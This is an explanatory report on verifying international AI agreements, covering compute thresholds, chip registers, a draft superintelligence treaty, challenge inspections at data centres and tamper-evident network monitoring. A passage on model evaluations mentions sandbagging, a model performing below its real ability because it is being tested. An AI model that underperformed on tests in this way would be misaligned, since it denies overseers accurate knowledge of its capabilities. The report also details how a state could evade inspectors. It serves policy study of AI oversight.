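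The agency also cannot account for Iran's most dangerous material. Its last estimate, from June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. That contains about 265 kilograms of the isotope used in bombs, or more than ten significant quantities, enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, but by late November 2026 they had not been able to do so for 17 months.

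## What would an AI agreement have to list, and who would write the list?

As of early December 2026, no international agreement on AI provides for inspections. The United States and China have only begun to discuss the subject. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes no way of checking this, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.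 In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The two presidents chose a subject that is difficult to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compared five types of agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI directly. They judged that states could verify very little about AI-enabled weapons today, and only somewhat more after five years of serious effort. Most proposals for an inspected agreement concern data centres. States can't yet verify rules on the computing done there either, but Harack and colleagues think five years of work would make that possible.

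### What states would declare

AI companies train a model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting arithmetic operations. The *Summary* (2026) of verification research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that a government that wants to check a limit on AI needs to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

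MIRI's researchers have written a full draft treaty for this purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would make states declare almost everything:

- **Chips.** Within 120 days, each state registers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register gives locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and the state updates it at least every 90 days. It also gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips.
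- **Training runs.** Developers can carry out runs below 10²² operations freely. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the state must report the run before it starts and give access to all the code and data. Larger runs are banned.
- **Model evaluations.** An international technical body can require tests of models trained within the limits.
- **Research.** The technical body classes some work on better algorithms and chips as prohibited and some as controlled. States must monitor the controlled research and make it available for review.

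The two numbers for training runs are compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which a run must be declared or restricted. Scher and colleagues describe them as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

Other researchers would put far fewer places on the list. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters. Harack and colleagues, however, assume that developers will learn to spread a large training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, a list of large sites would miss some of the most important projects.

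Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a hardware inventory modelled on the lists that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. It would cover a data centre's chips, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec considers the idea sound but unlikely to be adopted soon, because nobody has the authority to demand such an inventory.

| Proposal | Who would write and change the list | Who would see the data |
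|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body proposes most changes; the United States and China can each veto them | The technical body, which passes everything to the United States and China |
| Baker and colleagues | States choose the rules | Preferably secure devices that check the data in confidence |
| Harack and colleagues | States, in each agreement | Preferably a jointly verified data centre that runs the checks |
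| Krawec | A central authority with power over companies | That authority, in confidence |

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, examines how the two governments could take an earlier step, turning a general goal into a concrete claim that someone can check, whether through oversight, proofs or infrastructure. The researchers don't propose a finished list, and they think that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

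### Two governments with a veto

The MIRI draft makes the United States and China the only initial members of its Executive Council and lets them amend the treaty for every party if they both agree. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues say the council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board has 35 members. A council of two is more like New START's joint commission, except that the council's decisions would bind countries with no seat on it.

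A French company planning a run of 10²³ operations would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector at its data centre. Either could refuse. The technical body's staff could examine the company's code and training data under supervision, and the body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. By contrast, the IAEA may share what it learns from inspections only with its Board and with staff who need it. The draft forbids inspectors to carry away storage devices, but this would do little to protect a company whose most valuable secret is an idea that an expert could remember.

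Scher and colleagues would give both governments all the data because neither would trust an agency's word alone. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that this could make a deal harder to reach, since each rival would learn a great deal about the other's industry. Baker and colleagues describe devices that might reveal little beyond whether a state is complying. Both sides would vet these devices, which would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against what the operator has declared, without showing anyone the model. Harack (2026) also argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing states' or firms' secrets.

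Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round these devices and the chips' own security features until engineers make substantial progress. Governments could start whistleblower programmes and staff interviews sooner, but nobody knows how well these would work against a state that closely controls its employees.

### Are chips like plutonium?

Chips are the nearest thing in AI to nuclear material. Harack and colleagues point out that AI depends on chips, data and algorithms, and that chips are the easiest to control because they are physical. They are also hard to make. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. The MIRI draft counts chips in "H100-equivalents", so a faster chip counts for more, just as nuclear safeguards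 measure material in effective kilograms.

Counting is less effective at detecting misuse of chips than of plutonium. A state that wants to put safeguarded plutonium in a bomb must take it out of the plant, so the next count should come up short. But a state can train a forbidden model while every chip stays in its declared place. Inspectors therefore have to check what the chips are being used for as well as where they are.

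Baker and colleagues describe a kind of accounting for this purpose. Power meters and other sensors help estimate how much computing a data centre has done, and inspectors compare the total with the jobs the operator has declared:

unaccounted computing = estimated total − declared jobs

A data centre running 10,000 H100s at half their rated speed performs about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If an estimate of that total is off by 2 percent, the error is about 7.7 × 10²³ operations, which is 77 times the size at which the MIRI draft requires a run to be reported and more than three-quarters of the size at which it bans one. As with plutonium, the error grows with the size of the facility, so it would be larger at the largest data centres, which have more than 100,000 chips.

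The accounts alone could not rule out a forbidden run, but inspectors would have other evidence. They could repeat some declared jobs on a trusted computer to see whether the results match. Early experiments cited in the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) suggest that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other work.

### Scheduled chemicals and numbered missiles

Like scheduled chemicals, training runs carry obligations that increase with quantity. But an instrument can recognise a chemical by its fixed structure, whereas nobody can reliably predict from the plan for a training run what the model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit dangerous abilities directly, but they count operations instead because they can measure those in advance.

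A model can also become more dangerous after its developer has declared it. More training can add abilities, and users may find new ways of instructing an old model that make it perform much better. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of models that existed before the treaty. This limit wouldn't stop people from using the models that already exist. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them.

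The draft deals with unlisted inventions more strictly than the chemical treaty does. A new nerve agent can fall outside the treaty's schedules, as the one used on Navalny did. Under the draft, any training run large enough to report may use only techniques on an approved list, so a new method is forbidden until the technical body allows it. The draft also treats unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intention, which the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion depends on. The drawback is that developers would need permission for even a harmless improvement.

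The chip register most resembles New START's database of missiles, with a location and a serial number for each item. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also borrows from the missile treaties the idea of jointly monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and estimates that such monitoring could be ready in under two years. Monitors at the gate could notice a truckload of chips leaving, as the Americans at Votkinsk could count missiles leaving the plant.

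Chips are much harder to track than a few hundred missiles, because there are far more of them and they are easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100, yet the limit they propose is 16. To find the smallest clusters, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and the local police, who might work for the government that is cheating. Inspectors would also learn less from a chip's serial number than from a missile's, because someone in another country can rent the chip over the internet.

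### Tests and research

Scher and colleagues cite the exchange of missile test data under START I as a precedent for model evaluations. Unlike a missile, however, a model may perform below its real ability because it is being tested. Harack and colleagues list this problem, called sandbagging, among the open challenges. Test results would still be useful when they reveal a dangerous ability, but a reassuring result would be weaker evidence.

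The Additional Protocol is a direct precedent for covering research, but it isn't encouraging for the MIRI draft. Governments would promise only "every reasonable effort" to report private work on enrichment, and most advanced AI research is private too. Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do the most important work. They estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and someone working on a completely different approach to AI might need only a few colleagues and ordinary computers.

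### How a threshold goes out of date

Governments can write a compute threshold into a treaty in one line, but it will soon mean something different. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a certain ability takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today, then in two years it will take

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴

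operations, less than 3 percent as many. Under a treaty that required states to declare every run above 10²⁶, the first company to build such a model would have to declare it. Two years later, another company could build an equally capable one and have nothing to declare.

A threshold of 10²⁶ would already miss important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less training computation than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high. A government relying on those estimates might wrongly believe that its threshold covered some of these models.

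At a sixfold efficiency gain each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would not fall below the MIRI draft's lower limit of 10²⁴ for about two years and seven months. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of a threefold gain, which would extend that to a little over four years. Both rates are averages, and a single invention can bring a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of seven.

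Clusters too small to register would become a problem as well. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, after three years those operations would achieve as much as 10²⁶ do today. Negotiators could keep lowering the cluster limit to compensate, but they would have to cut it from 16 chips to less than one within two years, and inspectors would then be looking for individual computers. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly because a limit on computing can last only if algorithms stop improving so quickly.

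The speed of amendment therefore matters much more for AI than it did for chemicals. Governments took about 20 months to bring the Novichok entries into effect, and in that time sixfold annual gains would cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a twentieth. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either government could restore the old threshold by doing nothing. Under the chemical treaty's simplified procedure, by contrast, a change is approved if no government objects.

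### Who should hold the pen?

Researchers have written more about what to list than about who should decide. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, leaves to future work the questions of how an AI institution should make its main decisions, bring in technical experts, and balance worldwide representation against the interests of the leading AI countries.

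The case for letting companies write the list is that they know the technology best. Kaplan could correct the public estimates because Anthropic had the real figures. Companies also know which details would reveal secrets and which a dishonest operator could easily fake. Krawec notes that leading developers already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks, and suggests they could voluntarily add summaries of their computing use. They might agree to avoid stricter regulation, though a voluntary scheme would last only as long as they were willing to take part.

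The chemical weapons negotiations are evidence for consulting companies early, because trials at working plants exposed practical problems in the draft rules. But Western companies opposed the proposed fourth list, which covered possible future agents, and negotiators then dropped it. AI companies would have a stronger conflict of interest than chemical companies did. A pesticide maker lost little from a ban on nerve agents, but an AI company would be helping to set limits on its main product and would have reason to prefer a threshold just above its next model.

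A technical secretariat has no product to sell, and its staff can follow the technology full time. It can also have a lot of influence through its expertise and by writing the first draft. The IAEA secretariat wrote the first draft of the Additional Protocol, and twelve of the sixteen items on its manufacturing list stayed in the final text. But governments still expected to make the decisions. They removed the dual-use materials, and some later objected when the secretariat developed the state-level concept on its own.

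An AI agreement would also have no secretariat at the start. The IAEA had existed for 13 years when governments began to write the 1971 model agreement, and its staff had already inspected nuclear plants. The chemical negotiators had no such agency and wrote their schedules themselves, with advice from industry. Negotiators would probably have to write the first AI list in the same way, with a technical body taking over the updates later.

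Governments have the best claim to the final decision on the list because they must pass the laws, admit the inspectors and accept the risk to their secrets. The nuclear and chemical treaties show that governments with large industries tend to get the terms they want. West Germany won the strategic points that kept inspectors away from most of its machinery, and the United States proposed the thresholds adopted for Schedule 2 precursors. In AI, the United States and China would have similar influence, and other countries might have to accept a list they had little part in writing. Developing countries faced this problem with the nuclear suppliers' list and won a say in later changes but not in the original contents.

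The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that countries without leading AI companies could have a larger role, because they have no companies to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It recalls that in 1996, when a single state was blocking the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. This shows that an outsider can rescue a draft, but the treaty has never entered into force and still needs ratification by several countries, including the United States and China.

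## What would a right to inspect on suspicion mean for AI?

A government that thinks a rival has lied in its declarations will want to send inspectors. Researchers who favour a right to do so often start from the chemical weapons treaty. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes short-notice inspections of data centres, based on the treaty's challenge inspections. A hypothetical case shows how the treaty's rules might work for data centres.

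### Five days at a data centre

Suppose two rival states have banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, and adopted the chemical treaty's rules for challenge inspections. The host state has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips and says it uses them to answer customers' questions. Demand for such a service normally rises by day and falls at night, but the rival's infrared satellite images show the building giving off the same heat around the clock for two weeks. The rival suspects an undeclared training run and requests an inspection, citing the images as evidence.

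The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land and can keep them out for up to 108 hours afterwards, which makes five days. At half their rated speed, the chips perform about 4.3 × 10²³ operations a day, so in five days they can do

5 × 4.3 × 10²³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

operations. The host could start a new run after hearing about the inspection and finish one twice the banned size before anyone came in. More probably, it would stop the run already under way, copy the model and wipe the machines. A model with 100 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 200 gigabytes if each number is stored in two bytes. A connection carrying ten gigabits a second could send it to another site in under three minutes.

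Chemical weapons negotiators designed exit monitoring to detect shells leaving by truck. Inspectors may log vehicles but may not search people, so someone could carry an AI model out on a drive in their pocket. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that joint monitoring of network traffic could make it harder to move a model out improperly, but does not work out how. Chemical inspectors who arrive late may still find sarin in the drains, but a wiped computer may leave AI inspectors nothing to sample.

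Managed access causes further trouble, because the negotiators assumed that a site's secrets and the evidence of a violation would usually be different things.

| What the host may do | Effect in a warehouse suspected of holding sarin shells | Effect in the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Log off computers | Protects unrelated files | Hides the activity under inspection |
| Remove sensitive papers | Protects unrelated plans | May remove the plans for the training run |
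| Cover equipment | Leaves few places to hide a large stock of shells | Hides the number and type of chips and how they connect |
| Let inspectors choose some areas at random | Gives a good chance of finding a large stock | Helps with counting chips, but shows little about a finished run |

The host would have legitimate reasons to log off its computers, since they also hold customers' messages and the company's own models. Under the chemical weapons rules, it would then have to make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way, such as by offering electricity bills, computer logs and interviews with staff. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* likewise suggests examining the records of large training runs. But the operator writes the logs and could have falsified them, and the bills show only that the chips were busy. Unless an employee told them what had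 happened, the inspectors would probably be unable to confirm or dismiss the suspicion.

The same rules would work much better at a data centre the host had never declared. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared cluster larger than 16 H100s is a violation whatever it computes, so inspectors would only have to find the chips. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and a host would struggle to remove them all in five days without anyone noticing, although 17 chips would fit in a van. Inspectors would also need to know where to look, and Baker and colleagues warn that they would have difficulty finding data centres under water or otherwise well hidden.

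### Who could start an inspection, and who could stop it?

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues cuts the wait for access to 24 hours. During the wait, officials from a member state may inspect people as well as vehicles leaving the site. The chips in the example need about 56 hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the host could no longer start and finish a banned run before inspectors got in, though it could still erase evidence of an earlier one.

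Any member may request an inspection, and the technical body's own analysis can also lead to one. The draft calls for "credible information about dangerous AI activities" but does not define "credible". Both the host and the state that made the request must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

The draft's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Since its only initial members are the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their procedure on the chemical treaty, but they reversed its rule that an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Another version of the text, *Article X* on the website If Anyone Builds It, requires only a majority of the council. A majority of two members is both of them, so this change would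 matter only if the council grew.

Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to check each other mainly through their own intelligence services and continuous monitoring at declared sites. These methods would help in the imaginary case, but they would give neither government a right to enter an undeclared data centre in the other's territory, where a challenge inspection would be most useful.

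The draft also makes it procedurally easier to attack a data centre than to inspect one. A state with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence may take "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes. These are a last resort, and except in emergencies the state must first try measures such as sanctions. The state doesn't need the council's approval to act, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

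Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a worldwide network that would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, with unusual readings triggering inspections automatically. They want to avoid relying on one state to accuse another because formal challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful protector. They also examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that institutions supplied the inspectors in about 47 percent of multilateral cases, compared with 5 percent of bilateral ones. An agreement with many members would therefore probably need its own inspectorate.

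Two other proposals would change what inspectors do on site. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* favours inspectors who work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. If inspectors are always in the building, the host gets no notice period to exploit, but they have much more time to learn its secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that inspectors could look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. This exposes little, but it assumes that the remote monitoring can already show whether the host is complying.

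### Daley's three warnings

In the hypothetical case, the accusing state wants a yes or no answer, but most measurements that could provide one would also reveal other information. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, warns of three dangers connected to this problem and argues that each makes the others worse.

The first warning follows Coe and Vaynman, who showed that openness can reassure a rival and expose secrets at the same time. An inspector who measures how busy the chips are and how they connect can also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of a missile silo, which is conspicuous and has one purpose, with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large data centre is nearly as conspicuous as a silo but, like a fermenter, has both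 civilian and military uses.

Daley also warns that AI makes monitoring data more revealing. Even monthly totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and power use. The host also has to consider what a rival could extract from stored data with better tools in ten years.

The third concerns how much certainty is enough. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, regards this as a political decision. During the test-ban talks, opponents could always object that a bomb might be tested secretly in a large cavity. Opponents of an AI agreement could ask about a training run split between ten companies. Some would be raising a real defect, while others would only want to stop the agreement.

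The three might compound at the data centre. The host, fearing leaks, might offer only a monthly statement that no run exceeded the limit. Legislators in the other country might object that this would miss a run divided between sites, and demand records of the traffic between chips. The host would resist because those records would reveal far more. Better analytical software might help the monitors catch cheating, but it would also give the host more reason to refuse.

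This is a plausible account of how talks could fail, but the history is less discouraging than Daley's argument suggests. Better seismology let Washington ask for fewer test-ban inspections, and devices such as New START's neutron detector let inspectors settle a single question without learning missile secrets. Both reduced the access that states needed. Verification is harder for AI because developers keep changing how they train models, whereas a neutron detector measures a fixed physical property.

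Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from other information, and the host should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls it conjecture whether such equipment could resist a hostile state. Daley also wants rivals to test equipment together before they take fixed positions, as an international group of scientists did for the test ban. That group took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

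Daley also wants monitoring during training and a rapid challenge process, because if inspectors detect a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model, other states learn about it too late to respond. Another of Daley's conditions is that both sides want early warning. A country that expected a short lead in AI to give it lasting dominance would have little reason to give others that warning.

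### Can records replace access?

Large data centres are easier to monitor than most secret weapons programmes. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have enough for the most advanced models.

A visible building still doesn't show what its chips did last month. The monitors need a record that the host cannot alter later, made before anyone suspects anything. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, proposes a way to create one:

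1. Devices called network taps copy the data passing through the data centre's cables and calculate a "hash" of each piece. This is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data contain.
2. The rival state receives the signed fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the rival picks some fingerprints at random and asks the operator for the matching data.
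4. The operator enters the data into a sealed, guarded set of computers, which repeat the calculation and check it against the rules.
5. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the sealed system. The data stay in the building.

Neither state has to trust the other's chips. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified account of the design, explains that each state runs its own computers, which exchange signals with the other state's only as light, through devices too simple to hide a spying chip.

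This would remove most of the advantage the host gained from a five-day delay. The host could log off every screen in the building, but that would not change the evidence. If it wrote false records after the request, they would not match the fingerprints its rival already held, and if it deleted the real ones, it would fail the check.

Random checks can also limit how much cheating goes unnoticed. If a fraction p of the recorded traffic breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss it is

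(1 − p)ⁿ

If a share p of the traffic breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all find nothing wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if 300 checks find nothing wrong, the monitors can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the traffic breaks the rules. With 10,000 clean checks, that limit falls to 0.03 percent. A host that used 1 percent of its 10,000 chips for a secret run would need about 230 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, and monitors making 300 checks a day would almost certainly catch it long before then.

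That calculation covers only traffic that the taps record, and a model could be trained inside the building without sending anything out. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping the data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the centre. Tapping the connections inside is harder and would probably have to be done in stages.

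Training is also harder to check by repetition. When a model answers a question, the input and output are clear, so another computer can repeat the work. Repeating part of a large training run might tie up the entire data centre. One suggestion in the online discussion of Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, is to begin with checks on models in use and to audit finished models until checks on training are ready. The host in the example could try to rule out a secret training run by showing that answering customers accounted for all of its computing. But a small error in measuring the total could leave enough computing unaccounted for to carry out a large run.

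False alarms are a further problem. An honest check can fail because a cosmic ray changed a stored number or because software misjudged an unusual case. If one honest check in 10,000 fails this way, 300 checks a day will produce a false alarm about once a month, and 10,000 will produce one a day. More checks make cheating harder but also lead to more unfounded accusations, and a cheat could then dismiss a real detection as another malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to find the common errors in advance and agree on how to investigate a failed check.

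Few of these tools are ready to settle a dispute between rival states.

| Tool | How far it has come |
|---|---|
| Satellite images of large sites | Available now, but weak against small or well-hidden ones |
| Cameras and seals | In routine use in nuclear inspections; data centres already have cameras, but not under joint control |
| Ways of answering one question while revealing little else | Researchers have demonstrated a method on six limited tasks, according to Daley |
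| Taps, fingerprints and sealed audits | Proposed; many of the parts exist, but the full system is a draft |
| Mathematical proofs that a computation followed the rules, which reveal nothing else about it | Cankaya's alternative to sealed audits, if the proofs become practical |
| Chips that report or limit their own use | Proposed; Scher and colleagues expect owners could bypass current versions |

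Even a finished system would cover only declared data centres, because nobody can install taps at a site they don't know about. States would still need a right to visit suspicious buildings.

### Abuse of the trigger

If rival governments can start inspections, the one with the best satellites and the strongest motive can act quickly. It can also use an inspection request as a way to spy. It might name a site just as a secret military project begins there, and learn something from which rooms the host closes. It could also try to disrupt the host's work, because under the MIRI draft operators must switch off their chips if the technical body decides that its current checks can't give enough assurance. The chemical treaty's record also suggests the opposite danger, that no government ever makes a request.

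A secretariat could act for a country too weak to accuse a powerful one, and other governments would find it harder to dismiss its conclusions as hostile. But it would probably depend on governments for intelligence. The UN inspectors in Iraq did, and American agencies used the inspectors' equipment to spy. A secretariat would also struggle to keep good staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on advanced AI. An inspector who left for higher pay might join a competitor of a company they had just inspected.

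An automatic trigger would limit the staff's discretion, but someone would have to choose the reading that sets it off. If the threshold is low, inspectors will enter sensitive buildings because of innocent faults, and if it is high, a cheat who knows the number can stay just below it. A state could also dispute the measurement, as governments did when they argued over which tremors counted as suspicious.

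A council vote can stop a frivolous request, but it can also protect council members and their allies from inspection. This problem is extreme in the MIRI draft. The United States and China could together order up to 20 inspections a year in Brazil or India, which would have no vote on them, while each could refuse every inspection at home.

*Who watches the watchers*, a July 2026 essay, gives some evidence that this imbalance is common. A researcher coded 128 arms control agreements for the power to inspect, the burden of complying and the right to contest a finding. Inspection powers and burdens tended to increase together, but rights to contest did not increase as much. Agreements with many members offered more consultation and weaker inspection powers than those between two states. The essay acknowledges that such coding can't show which countries bear the burden.

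The essay also argues that lopsided agreements don't last, and cites India, which rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and built a bomb. That claim goes too far, because the treaty has lasted more than fifty years and nearly every state without nuclear weapons belongs to it. Weaker states may stay in an unequal agreement if it also protects them from their neighbours. They would have less reason to accept one that let two powerful countries inspect everyone except themselves.

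Of these options, the chemical treaty's voting rule seems the hardest for a powerful suspect to abuse, since any member can start an inspection and no single country can stop it. But the rule protects a host less against malicious requests, so an AI agreement that adopted it would have to rely more on limits on inspectors during the visit.

A narrow mandate would help most. The request could be limited to whether the site had carried out a run above 10²⁴ operations between two dates. Inspectors would have no right to investigate anything else, and the host's escorts could hold them to that limit. Both sides could approve a pool of inspectors in advance, as the MIRI draft provides, so that the host couldn't use up the 24 hours by rejecting inspectors.

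A host could also have a better way to check the monitoring equipment than Iraq had. In Cankaya's design, the operator calculates the same fingerprints as the rival's device and compares the two sets, so the operator can tell whether the device is sending out anything extra.

Confidentiality is the weakest safeguard. The MIRI draft's ban on taking away storage devices covers approved training runs, but its article on challenge inspections doesn't repeat the ban. That article limits inspectors' reports to what is relevant to the agreement, but this would give little protection while the technical body has to pass everything it receives to the US and Chinese governments. The draft could exempt challenge inspections from that duty and have the body pass on only the answer to the question in the request, but the two governments would then have to accept the answer without seeing the evidence.
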